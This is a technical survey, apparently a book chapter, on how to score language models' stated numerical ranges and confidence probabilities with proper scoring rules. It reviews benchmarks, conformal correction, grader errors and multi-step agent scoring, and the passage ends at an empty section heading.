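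## Scoring the ranges a language model gives for its own numerical estimates

A language model can give a range for a numerical estimate, such as "between 4.5 and 5 million people, with 90% confidence". Once the true number is known, an auditor can score that range the same way as a weather forecast. No one has to judge whether the answer was right, as they would when scoring the model's confidence in its answer to a history question. Numerical ranges are therefore the most direct way to apply scoring rules to a model's reports about itself.

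### Ways to obtain a distribution

The simplest method is to ask for a range at a named level, such as 90%. The auditor can also ask for several quantiles, or for the parameters of a named distribution. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, tried both quantiles and parameters with two OpenAI models and found that the choice made little difference. When asking for the parameters of a log-normal distribution, the auditor has to warn the model that the first one is the logarithm of the median. Otherwise the model may enter 30 for a price of 30 dollars, which gives a median of about 10 trillion dollars.

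Other methods don't use the range the model states. One is to ask the same question many times and measure the spread of the answers. This spread may have little to do with how wrong the answers are. For example, a model that gives the same wrong number every time has a spread of zero.

Another method uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer has to be a single whole number, the probabilities for the first token form a distribution over answers. This method requires access to the probabilities, which many companies don't provide in enough detail.

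A researcher with access to the model's internals can skip the sampling. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict seven quantiles of the model's answers from the model's internal activations before it wrote any digits. On artificial series, the probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the answers the model then gave. Coverage fell to 82% on kinds of real data the probe hadn't been trained on. These figures measure agreement with the model's own answers, not how often the ranges would contain the true next value.

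Finally, a program can build the distribution from smaller judgments. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the model one piece of evidence at a time and asks what value it implies and how strongly. A program then combines the replies with a starting estimate by Bayes' rule. For example, a starting estimate of 100 ± 10 and a source implying 110 ± 10 give 105 ± 7.1. Counting a copy of that source as a second source would give 106.7 ± 5.8, a narrower range with no new information, so the method first groups sources that repeat each other.

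With all five models tested, this gave a lower normalised CRPS than asking for an estimate and a range in one pass. The improvement was smallest for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.259 to 0.258) and largest for GPT-5.4-mini (0.541 to 0.020). Some of the gain may come from the starting estimate, which the program calculates from historical data where it can. Chen and colleagues gave the one-pass method the same starting estimate, which closed about 30% of the gap between the two methods in an overall forecasting score.

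Any of these distributions will do for making a good forecast, but an auditor checking the model's self-reported confidence has to score the range the model stated. The other distributions are useful for comparison, because if a model's answers vary far more than its stated range allows, the two measures of its uncertainty are inconsistent.

### A thousand questions from the news

*QuantSightBench*, from April 2026, is the broadest test of stated ranges. It tested 11 models on 1,000 questions written from news articles. For example, the models had to estimate the year's shortfall in silver supply, in millions of ounces. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models' training data ended before September 2025. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before stating a 90% range.

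None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%). DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error for a calibrated model would be about one percentage point, so even the best result is too low to be explained by chance. If the errors were normal on the log scale and the ranges correctly centred, 79.1% coverage would mean the ranges were 24% too narrow, and 61.5% would mean they were 47% too narrow.

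The benchmark uses the interval score on the log scale, and GPT-5.4 scored 7.32. Assuming natural logarithms, a calibrated forecaster would get that score if its typical error were a factor of nearly six (7.32/4.13 = 1.77, and e^1.77 ≈ 5.9). GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6%) but a clearly better score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 68.0% coverage and a relatively poor score, because its ranges were wide and still missed often. Multiplying all its ranges by a constant to bring coverage up to 90% would make them much wider.

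When the prompt didn't name a confidence level, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and both scores got worse by more than half. An auditor who leaves out the level also has no target to compare coverage with. More reasoning before the answer raised coverage for Claude Opus 4.5 from 65.4% to 72.6%, but GPT-5.1 did best at the medium reasoning setting.

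Coverage also fell as answers got larger. Most models' ranges covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but most covered less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several covered less than half. Part of this drop, though probably a small part, comes from grouping questions by their outcomes, because unusually large outcomes are more often above even a perfect forecaster's ranges. For example, if a calibrated forecaster is typically off by a factor of two, and the questions' typical sizes have a standard deviation of one and a half powers of ten around 100, its 90% ranges would still cover about 87% of answers near 300,000. An auditor can avoid the problem entirely by grouping questions by the middle of the stated range, which doesn't depend on the outcome.

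### Whether the ranges widen with the errors

If a model's self-reported confidence is informative, its ranges should be wider where its estimates are less reliable. *QuantSightBench* tests this by plotting the width of each range against the error of its midpoint, with both divided by the true answer. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors for all models, though the strength of the trend varied a lot. *QuantSightBench* concludes that the models adjust their uncertainty to some degree according to the difficulty of the question.

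A positive trend between relative width and relative error is weaker evidence than it appears, because dividing both the width and the error by the true answer can make them rise and fall together. Suppose a model gives the range 80 to 120 for every question, and the true answers are 100, 50 and 25. The relative widths are then 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, and the relative errors, measured from the middle of the range, are 0, 1 and 3. Both increase even though the range never changes.

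The number of searches gives a better test, because the model chooses it before anyone knows the answer. Coverage fell steadily from about 86% on questions with one search to 65% on questions with five. The models probably searched more on harder questions, which suggests that their ranges don't widen enough when a question is hard. If we again assume centred ranges and normal errors on the log scale, the ranges were about 10% too narrow after one search and 43% too narrow after five. On those assumptions, if the typical error was twice as large on the five-search questions as on the one-search questions, the ranges were only about 27% wider. These figures pool all the models, so some of the fall in coverage may come from less well-calibrated models searching more.

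The ranges therefore seem to carry some information about difficulty, but their widths vary too little between easy and hard questions. A single correction factor for all questions would make the ranges too wide on easy questions and leave them too narrow on hard ones. To test this directly, an auditor could bin the questions by the width of the stated range on the log scale, as the ENCE does with stated spreads, and check whether coverage is the same in every bin.

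### Ranges that ignore the requested level

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a benchmark built from Science Olympiad questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models answer with a range between two whole powers of ten. Across three small commercial models, ranges stated with 99% confidence contained the answer only about 65% of the time.

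The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on 500 test questions. The interval scores are in powers of ten, and lower is better.

| Requested level | Coverage, stated range | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated range | Score, token probabilities | Score, stated range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
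| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Asking the model for a higher confidence level hardly changed how often its ranges contained the answer. The interval score penalizes a miss ten times more at 99% than at 90%, and the model's score rose by a factor of 8.5, so misses account for nearly all of the score. The answers that the 90% ranges missed were at least three powers of ten outside them on average, unless the ranges averaged more than five powers of ten wide. The official answers are rough estimates, so some of these misses may be due to errors in the answer key.

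Ranges derived from token probabilities had much better coverage than the stated ranges at every level. At 90%, however, their interval score was worse, because their extra width added more to the penalty than the avoided misses removed. An auditor looking only at coverage would have preferred the ranges derived from token probabilities.

### Correcting the ranges from outside

The last column of the table uses a conformal correction, a method that widens ranges according to how far earlier ones missed. Epstein and colleagues based this correction on a separate set of 500 questions with known answers.

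1. For each of the n known questions, calculate how far the answer y lies outside the stated range from L to U, which is s = max(L − y, y − U). This is negative if the answer is inside.
2. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest.
3. For coverage 1 − α, take the number in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. Replace every new range with L − q to U + q.

Suppose there are nine questions with known answers, the target is 80%, and the sorted numbers are −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6. Then k is 8 and q is 3, so a new range of 10⁴ to 10⁶ widens to 10¹ to 10⁹.

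If the new question is of the same kind as the known ones, its s is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 questions. The chance that it is no larger than q is then at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the original ranges. In the experiment, the corrected ranges came close to their nominal coverage, and the interval score at the 99% level fell by 59% on average across the three models.

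But the correction leaves the model's own ranges as poorly calibrated as before. The corrected range comes from the record of past misses, which the model may never have seen, and the model will state the same narrow range the next time someone asks. The correction would achieve the same coverage for a model that answered "between 1 and 10" to every question, although the corrected ranges would be enormous. The improved score therefore reflects the model and the correction together. For the audit, q is the informative number because it measures how much wider the model's ranges needed to be.

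The correction also does little to account for uncertainty that varies from question to question, because it adds the same amount to every range. In the example above, widths of one and three powers of ten become seven and nine, so the second range goes from three times as wide as the first to only about 1.3 times. Coverage is guaranteed only on average over all questions, a limitation that Barber and colleagues studied for medical predictions. The guarantee no longer holds if an auditor calculates q from questions with small answers and applies it to questions with large ones.

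### A hypothesis about the missing tails

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation, called the perception tunnel, for the flat coverage. They suppose that the model has a full distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it each time it responds. The slice always contains a share β of the probability, but its position varies at random. The model then states the correct range for the slice, so a range stated at level c contains only a share cβ of the full distribution. If the full distribution is calibrated, coverage cannot exceed β, whatever confidence level the auditor requests.

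The figures for GPT-4o-mini provide a rough test. The best single value of β is about 0.65, which implies coverage of 59%, 62% and 65% at the three levels. The observed coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%, each with a standard error of about two points. The fit is passable, but the simpler explanation that the model gives much the same range whatever level is requested fits at least as well. It implies coverage of about 62% at all three levels.

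Asking the same question repeatedly could distinguish the two explanations. With β = 0.65 and a requested level of 99%, the tunnel hypothesis implies that the lower end of the range will vary between attempts, from about the 0.3rd to the 35th percentile of the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under this hypothesis, an auditor who asks many times can take the 0.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 99.5th percentile of the upper ends, and the result will approach the 99% range of the full distribution, whatever β is. If the model instead ignores the requested level, its answers may barely vary, and combining them would widen the range very little.

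They did not run this experiment, which would need hundreds of answers per question to estimate a 0.5th percentile. Success would show only that the model's full distribution is wider than the ranges it states. If that distribution is badly centred, a range taken from its correct tails can still miss the true value.

In *QuantSightBench*, the larger models GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all widened their ranges as the requested confidence level rose from 80% to 95%, but not by enough. Their coverage fell further short of the requested level at higher levels.

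### Full distributions for obscure averages

A model's training data may include the answer to a general-knowledge question, in which case the audit tests its memory. Renda and colleagues avoid this by using 178 statistics calculated from survey, salary and investment data, most of them for narrow groups. One is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The model gives a full distribution for each average. The researchers explain in the prompt that the spread should describe uncertainty about the average, not the variation between people, which would make the spreads far too wide.

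One test compared each model's CRPS with that of a simple estimate from five randomly drawn records. OpenAI's o4-mini had 2.42 times the loss of that estimate on salaries, 1.17 times on health and 1.01 times on investments. The other models had broadly similar or worse ratios, so a model's general knowledge was at best about as useful as five records. Because the ratio uses the average CRPS over a whole subject area, the statistics with the largest values affect it most.

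Whether larger stated spreads went with larger errors depended more on the subject than on the model. They did on the health data, but often didn't on the salary and investment data. On investments, even for the best models, a range had to extend three stated standard deviations on either side of the mean to cover 80% of the true values, compared with 1.28 for a calibrated normal forecast. An auditor who had checked only the health questions would have trusted the stated spreads too much on the other subjects.

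### Predicting how well a program or a model will perform

Language models can also be asked to estimate how well software performs. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms would infer from data which variables influence which others. The models' ranges contained the algorithms' true average performance in 15.9% of cases. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 39.4%, compared with 36.5% for randomly drawn ranges.

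These figures are hard to interpret as calibration. The researchers averaged the ranges from three prompts, only one of which named a level (95%), so coverage has no clear target. Lower coverage than random ranges also doesn't mean a worse forecast. A range with two random ends on a scale from 0 to 1 is a third of the scale wide on average, and could easily have higher coverage than a narrower, better-placed one. An interval score would have allowed a fair comparison if all the prompts had named the same level.

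On artificial data sets, the average width of the ranges grew from 2.6 to 18.1 as the number of variables rose from 12 to 60, while coverage fell from 20% to 6%. But one of the four performance measures is a count of errors in the network of variables, which naturally grows with the number of variables. The ranges may therefore be wider because the error counts are larger, not because the model is less certain.

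*Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model's own work. Llama 3.2 11B wrote summaries, translations, program code and other long answers, and the task was to predict each answer's quality score, with a 95% range. In one method, the same model read the answer and a few scored examples, then stated the range. In another, a statistical program calculated the range from how closely three answers to the same request agreed.

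With 16 scored examples for each method, the program had a typical error of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a CRPS of 0.10, compared with 0.22 and 0.14 for the model. With more training data, the program's 95% ranges covered about 79% of the scores, while the model's own ranges covered about 44%. The agreement between the answers thus contained information about quality that the model's stated ranges left out. Like the conformal correction, though, the program had to be fitted to past scores.

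### Newer models

Most of these results concern models that were no longer the strongest by late 2026. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is an exception, as its tests include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models write and run code to analyse artificial data, for example to estimate how much irrigation increases soil erosion. A program generated the data, so the true effect is known.

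For every model, 95% ranges for the estimated effects covered the truth less than 95% of the time. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score on the main exam and passed 96% of its yes-or-no tasks, but its ranges covered only 46% of the true effects. Each run included few effect-estimation tasks (7 on one exam and 34 on the other), so the exact coverage is uncertain. But even with seven tasks, coverage that low would be very unlikely if the ranges were correctly calibrated. The ranges may be too narrow because an error bar calculated from data usually reflects only the limited size of the sample, not the chance that the analysis adjusted for the wrong variables or mishandled noisy measurements.

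The ranges also count towards the overall score, but Leban and colleagues cap the loss for each task at 10 after adjusting for scale. The cap stops one enormous miss from deciding the ranking, but it also means the score is no longer proper. If a model is so unsure that an honest range would by itself incur a loss above 10, a narrow range can't score worse, and it scores better if it happens to contain the true value.

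## Scoring a model's stated probability that its answer is right

Most questions people ask language models don't have numerical answers, so a model can't express its uncertainty as a range. It can instead state the probability that its answer is right. This is a forecast of a yes-or-no event, so the Brier score and the logarithmic score can grade it. But the model also produces the answer it is assessing, which causes problems that weather forecasters don't have.

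### From an answer to a score

The audit has four steps.

1. Define the event "this answer is correct", including what happens if the model gives no answer.
2. Ask the model for an answer and for the probability p that it is right.
3. Grade the answer without looking at p, and set y to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Average the Brier score, (p − y)², or the logarithmic score, −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, over all answers.

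For the second step, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, ask the model to choose one of four options and give its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. In their prompt, 100 means certain, 50 means a coin flip and 25 means a random guess among the four options.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) describes a version for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a search engine. The model reads the transcript of its run up to its last action, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the task succeeded and the probability that this verdict is right. If the verdict is "no" with a probability of 90%, the confidence in success is 10%. Recording it as 90% would penalize the model for correctly predicting failure.

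The auditor can ask for the probability before or after the model answers, but the event being predicted is slightly different in each case. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model gives the right date, 1804, on seven attempts out of ten and 1805 on the others. Before it answers, the best probability to state is 70%. Afterwards, it may do better by stating a higher probability on the attempts that produced 1804. The auditor has to score each probability using the grade from the same attempt.

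As with the bent coin, if a stated probability p is accurate, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), the variance that p implies. An auditor can therefore average p(1 − p) over all answers and compare the result with the actual Brier score. A large difference shows that the stated confidences are wrong.

The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score matters most when the stated confidence is very high. Suppose a model is wrong once in 100 answers but states 99.99% confidence, which implies one error in 10,000. Stating 99.99% instead of 99% raises its average Brier score by only 0.0001, but raises its average logarithmic score from 0.056 to 0.092 nats. The logarithmic score is therefore better at exposing false claims of near-certainty.

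### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models each answer 70% of the questions correctly.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Logarithmic score (nats) | Average of p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on half the questions and 50% on the rest, and right that often | 0.17 | 0.509 | 0.17 |
| Always 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.21 |
| Always 95% | 0.2725 | 0.935 | 0.0475 |

The model that always says 70% and the model that says either 90% or 50% are both calibrated. The second scores better by 0.04 because its confidence separates easier questions from harder ones. A user could accept its 90% answers and check the others.

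The model that always gives 95% scores 0.0625 worse than the one that always gives 70%, which is the square of its overconfidence of 0.25. It would have done better by giving 50% every time, for a score of 0.25. The last column shows this overconfidence without sorting answers into bins, because the actual Brier score is nearly six times what the stated confidences imply. But this comparison can miss errors, since a model that always gives 50% gets 0.25 in both columns, whatever its accuracy.

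### Models of unequal ability

Now suppose a model is right 95% of the time but always says 80%. Its Brier score is

0.95 × 0.2² + 0.05 × 0.8² = 0.07.

Another model is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Its confidence is accurate, but its Brier score is 0.24. The logarithmic score also favors the stronger model, at 0.292 nats against 0.673. The stronger model scores better because it is easier to predict whether its answers are right, even though it misstates its reliability. Only the miscalibration part of the Brier score, 0.0225 for the stronger model and 0 for the weaker one, ranks them the other way. An auditor therefore can't use average scores to rank the honesty of models that differ in ability.

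Even when two models get the same questions, they forecast different events, because each forecasts the grade of its own answer. An auditor could instead ask every model about one fixed set of answers, but the results might not carry over to the models' own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite a finding that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

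A model can also improve its score by giving worse answers. Suppose it thinks options A and B are equally likely to be right and C is certainly wrong. If it answers A and states 50%, its Brier score is 0.25. If it answers C and states 0%, its score is a perfect 0. A proper scoring rule only guarantees that, for a given answer, the model does best by stating the true probability. The rule gives it no reason to choose the best answer, so the auditor should always report accuracy next to the score.

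For the same reason, random guessing is a misleading benchmark. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, which is better than the 0.21 of the calibrated model that is right 70% of the time. A fairer benchmark for a model with accuracy a is a(1 − a), the score it would get by stating a every time.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

Some replies contain no usable answer. The model may refuse, or write a paragraph where the grading program requires a letter. If the auditor leaves these replies out, a model can improve its score by refusing hard questions.

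To avoid this, ffrench-Constant and colleagues count each such reply as a randomly chosen option with a confidence of 25%. Such a guess has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. An answer with an accurate confidence of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is higher than 0.1875 for every p between 25% and 75%. A model with accurate confidences could therefore lower its expected score by refusing whenever its confidence fell in that range.

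The results also don't show whether the rule affected the published scores, because they list only the number of non-refused replies for each model. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time and scored 0.133, ahead of GPT-5 Low at 0.141. If those scores exclude refusals, applying the rule would change them to about 0.143 and 0.142.

Models also refuse for reasons other than doubt. Most refusals came on questions about a specific word in a well-known book, and in most of those cases the models declined to reproduce copyrighted text. An auditor should report the refusal rate separately and check whether the ranking changes on questions that all the models answered.

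### Wording, and confidences near 100%

Researchers disagree about how much the wording of the request matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe stated confidence as sensitive to phrasing. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it stayed stable when they paraphrased the prompt and was reasonably well calibrated on factual questions.

However, a paraphrase may leave the scale and its examples unchanged, and these can also influence the stated numbers. The prompt by ffrench-Constant and colleagues gives 25 as the number for a random guess. On questions whose answers the models could not have known, high-performing models tended to state 25% even though they were right far more often. An auditor can test for such effects by running the same questions with several scales and sets of examples.

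Another problem is that models often state confidences close to 100%. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on 201 tasks from Tau2-Bench, a test of conversational agents. The model's stated confidences clustered near 90%, 95% and 100%. Their logarithmic loss was 5.66 nats higher than the loss from stating the overall success rate every time.

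Raghu and colleagues then recalibrated the confidences with a fitted curve that maps each stated value to a corrected one. This lowered the loss by 5.67 nats, leaving it only 0.008 nats below the loss from always stating the success rate. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, changed by only 0.010. An auditor looking only at the AUROC would have seen almost none of the improvement. The corrected confidences were on the right scale but still hardly distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

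The size of that gap depends on how the auditor treats a stated 100%, since a wrong answer at 100% has an infinite logarithmic loss. A failed run has a loss of 3.0 nats at 95% and 4.6 nats at 99%, so an average gap of 5.66 is possible only if many failed runs had confidences above 99%. A failure at 100% has a loss of 6.9 nats if the program replaces 100% with a cap of 99.9%, and 13.8 nats if the cap is 99.9999%. When a model can state only whole percentages, one reasonable choice is to read 100% as 99.5%, which gives a loss of 5.3 nats. The auditor should fix the cap in advance. The Brier score doesn't need a cap, because the loss on a single answer is never more than 1.

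### When the grader is wrong

Suppose the grader reverses a random share e of the grades. For answers that are right with probability q and have a stated confidence of p, the expected Brier score rises by

e(2q − 1)(2p − 1).

If e is 5%, the score of a model that is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence rises from 0.0475 to 0.088, while the score of a model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence rises only from 0.240 to 0.242. Grading errors therefore worsen scores most for accurate models whose high confidence is well founded.

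Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, found a similar pattern with the AUROC. They compared human and automated grades of answers from four small language models. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, stated confidence was the best of seven measures of uncertainty, with an AUROC of 0.92 under the human grades. Its AUROC fell by an average of 0.11 under the automated graders that agreed best with people, and by 0.22 under mediocre ones. Measures that barely separated right answers from wrong ones lost much less, and some appeared to improve.

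Ilia and Aziz also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language models and found that 91% used automated graders. Only 23% of those papers checked the grader against human judgments. Even a grader that usually agrees with people can distort the comparison, because the effect of its mistakes depends on whether they fall on answers given with high or low confidence.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) audited the program used to grade a test of six models on financial documents. The program checked each answer for the expected text or number. It failed some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". For one question, the key required a detail that the question hadn't asked for, and only 12 of 36 answers passed, all from the three models that happened to include it.

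Among the answers marked wrong, the share with a stated confidence of at least 80% fell from 72% to about 50% after a provisional regrading. Those high-confidence answers were thus more likely than the others to have been misgraded. An auditor with little time for human review should start with them but also check a random sample of all the answers, since reviewing only high-confidence answers marked wrong would bias the result in the models' favour.

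### Tasks with many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can grade the result, and its chance of success changes along the way. Raghu and colleagues propose the Trajectory Proper Score for confidences stated at every step. Let F_t be the probability, stated at step t, that the task will eventually succeed. Let Y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Written as a loss, the score for a run of T steps is

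w₁S(F₁, Y) + w₂S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y),

where S is a strictly proper score such as the Brier score and the weights are positive and add up to 1. By default, early steps get more weight, because misjudgments there can affect everything that follows:

w_t = 2(T − t + 1)/(T(T + 1)).

For three steps, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If an agent states 60%, then 40% after a failed search, then 90%, and finally succeeds, its loss is 0.16/2 + 0.36/3 + 0.01/6 = 0.20.

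Raghu and colleagues prove that this score is strictly proper for the whole sequence. At each step, given everything that has happened so far, the expected loss is lowest when the agent states the true chance of success from there. Since every weight is positive, the expected total is lowest only if the agent does this at every step. The proof doesn't require the steps to be independent, but an auditor judging how much evidence there is still has to count runs, because thirty confidences about one run share a single outcome.

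Scoring the average of an agent's stated confidences can reward exaggeration. Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 50% at the first of two steps and 90% at the second. If it states both accurately, the average is 70%, and the expected Brier score at the second step is 0.13. If it states 100% at the second step instead, the average rises to 75%, closer to 90%, and the expected score improves to 0.1125. Scoring only the last confidence avoids this but leaves the earlier ones unchecked.

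Many runs also reach a step limit before they succeed or fail. Raghu and colleagues ran 500 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They excluded 192 runs that ended when the agent produced unreadable output, because such failures probably depend on how well the task was going. Of the remaining 308 runs, 145 (47%) hit the step limit. These lasted three times as long as the completed runs, which suggests that the tasks were harder. Yet the average stated confidence was nearly the same in both groups, which an auditor would miss by scoring only the completed runs.

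In theory, the auditor can score an unfinished run by averaging the losses for success and failure, weighted by the chance that the run would have succeeded if it had continued. That chance is usually unknown, so Raghu and colleagues counted the unfinished WebShop runs as failures. With recalibrated confidences, this lowered the average loss from 0.816 to 0.657 nats. The recalibrated confidences were low, so counting the runs as failures improved their score whether or not the forecasts were accurate. For another measure of confidence, which averaged above 50%, the same assumption raised the loss by 2.07 nats.

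An auditor can avoid the problem by defining the event as success within the step limit. A run that reaches the limit then counts as a failure, but the auditor has to give the agent the limit before it states its confidence.

### Two hundred multiple-choice questions

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 models on 200 private questions. The questions were split equally among four categories: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of single words from well-known books, and facts the models couldn't know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times. A human volunteer also answered every question, with internet access and one minute for each.

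The table shows selected results. The fourth column is the a(1 − a) benchmark, and the last column is the improvement over it.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for a constant confidence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
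| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini was right more often, while Claude's confidences better separated right answers from wrong ones. The human volunteer's confidences separated them best, although one person's answers to 200 questions are weak evidence about people in general.

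Five models scored worse than the random-guessing benchmark of 0.1875. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, still scored better than it would have with a constant confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored equally well with a constant confidence of 69%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, even though it was one of Google's newer models. Nearly all its confidences were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relationship to whether its answers were right.

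The mix of questions probably made it easier for models to do well. Suppose a model is right on 25% of the unknowable questions and 90% of the others. If it recognised which questions were unknowable and stated 25% confidence on those and 90% on the rest, it would improve on a constant confidence by 0.079, as much as Claude Opus 4.6 did. It could do this even if it couldn't tell which of its calculations or quotations were wrong.

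### Documents, charts and portraits

In Sánchez's September 2026 audit, six models worked as agents to answer 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the documents needed for the answer in the folder, and three times with many irrelevant documents added. All six models were less accurate when the irrelevant documents were included.

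Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Its 97 answers in that range had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% were right.

Sánchez didn't compute Brier scores, but the averages published for each range of confidence can be used to approximate them. GPT-5.6-sol scored about 0.166, worse than the 0.142 it would have got by saying 83% every time. Fable 5 scored about 0.093, slightly better than the 0.095 it would have got by saying 89% every time. Fable 5's stated confidence was accurate on average but gave users little help in finding its mistakes.

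In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (August 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues showed 19 models 198 portraits, one at a time, and asked whether each was a photograph or AI-generated and how confident the model was. Most of the 14 models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5 were among the five tested in July. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 0.1 points above its accuracy, and Fable 5's was 5.7 points below. Their Brier scores of 0.073 and 0.070 were the best in the study, compared with 0.098 for the best model tested in June.

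These gaps use an accuracy measure that gives real photographs half the weight, although they were only a third of the images. When every image counts equally, GPT-5.6-sol was about 2 points overconfident and Fable 5 about 9.5 points underconfident. Fable 5 was right on 92.4% of the images, so it could have matched its Brier score of 0.070 by stating 92% confidence every time. It stated higher confidence on average when it was right, but its general underconfidence cancelled the benefit to its score.

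Sánchez also gave both models a quiz that involved reading values from charts, so the two studies together cover four conditions.

| Task | GPT-5.6-sol, average confidence | GPT-5.6-sol, share right | Fable 5, average confidence | Fable 5, share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Detecting AI portraits | 92.9% | 90.9% | 82.9% | 92.4% |
| Relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
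| Full folder of documents | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol was nearly calibrated on charts but overconfident by 19 points on the full folder, because its accuracy fell by 18 points while its confidence barely changed. Fable 5 was underconfident on charts and portraits but overconfident on the full folder. Neither model's average confidence closely tracked task difficulty. Calibration measured on a single task therefore depends partly on how closely the model's accuracy on that task happens to match its usual confidence.

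The comparison is rough because the prompts and settings differed between tasks, and some of the apparent overconfidence on documents comes from the grader. Prompts can also change the answers. When Kim and colleagues varied the example images at the start of the prompt, the average model changed its answer at least once in six passes on about a quarter of the portraits, partly because of random variation between runs.

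*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 ways of measuring a model's uncertainty on trivia, mathematics and programming. How well they worked depended on the type of task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

The way researchers select questions can also make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If the test designers then drop half of the questions it got right, to make the test harder, the model will be right on only 67% of the remaining questions, though its stated confidence on them is still 80%.

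### What developers publish

Developers rarely publish these checks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They note that OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report included such results and showed how training on human feedback had affected the model's calibration.

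Developers sometimes report how often a model declines to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 on factual questions to be answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. This is evidence about when the model answers, but it doesn't test a stated probability. A model that answers whenever its confidence exceeds 50% would answer and abstain on the same questions whether it reported that confidence as 60% or 95%.

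As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, most benchmarks developers already use grade each answer as right or wrong. To compute a Brier score, a developer would only have to ask the model for a probability with each answer.

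## Testing whether stated confidence reflects the model's internal state

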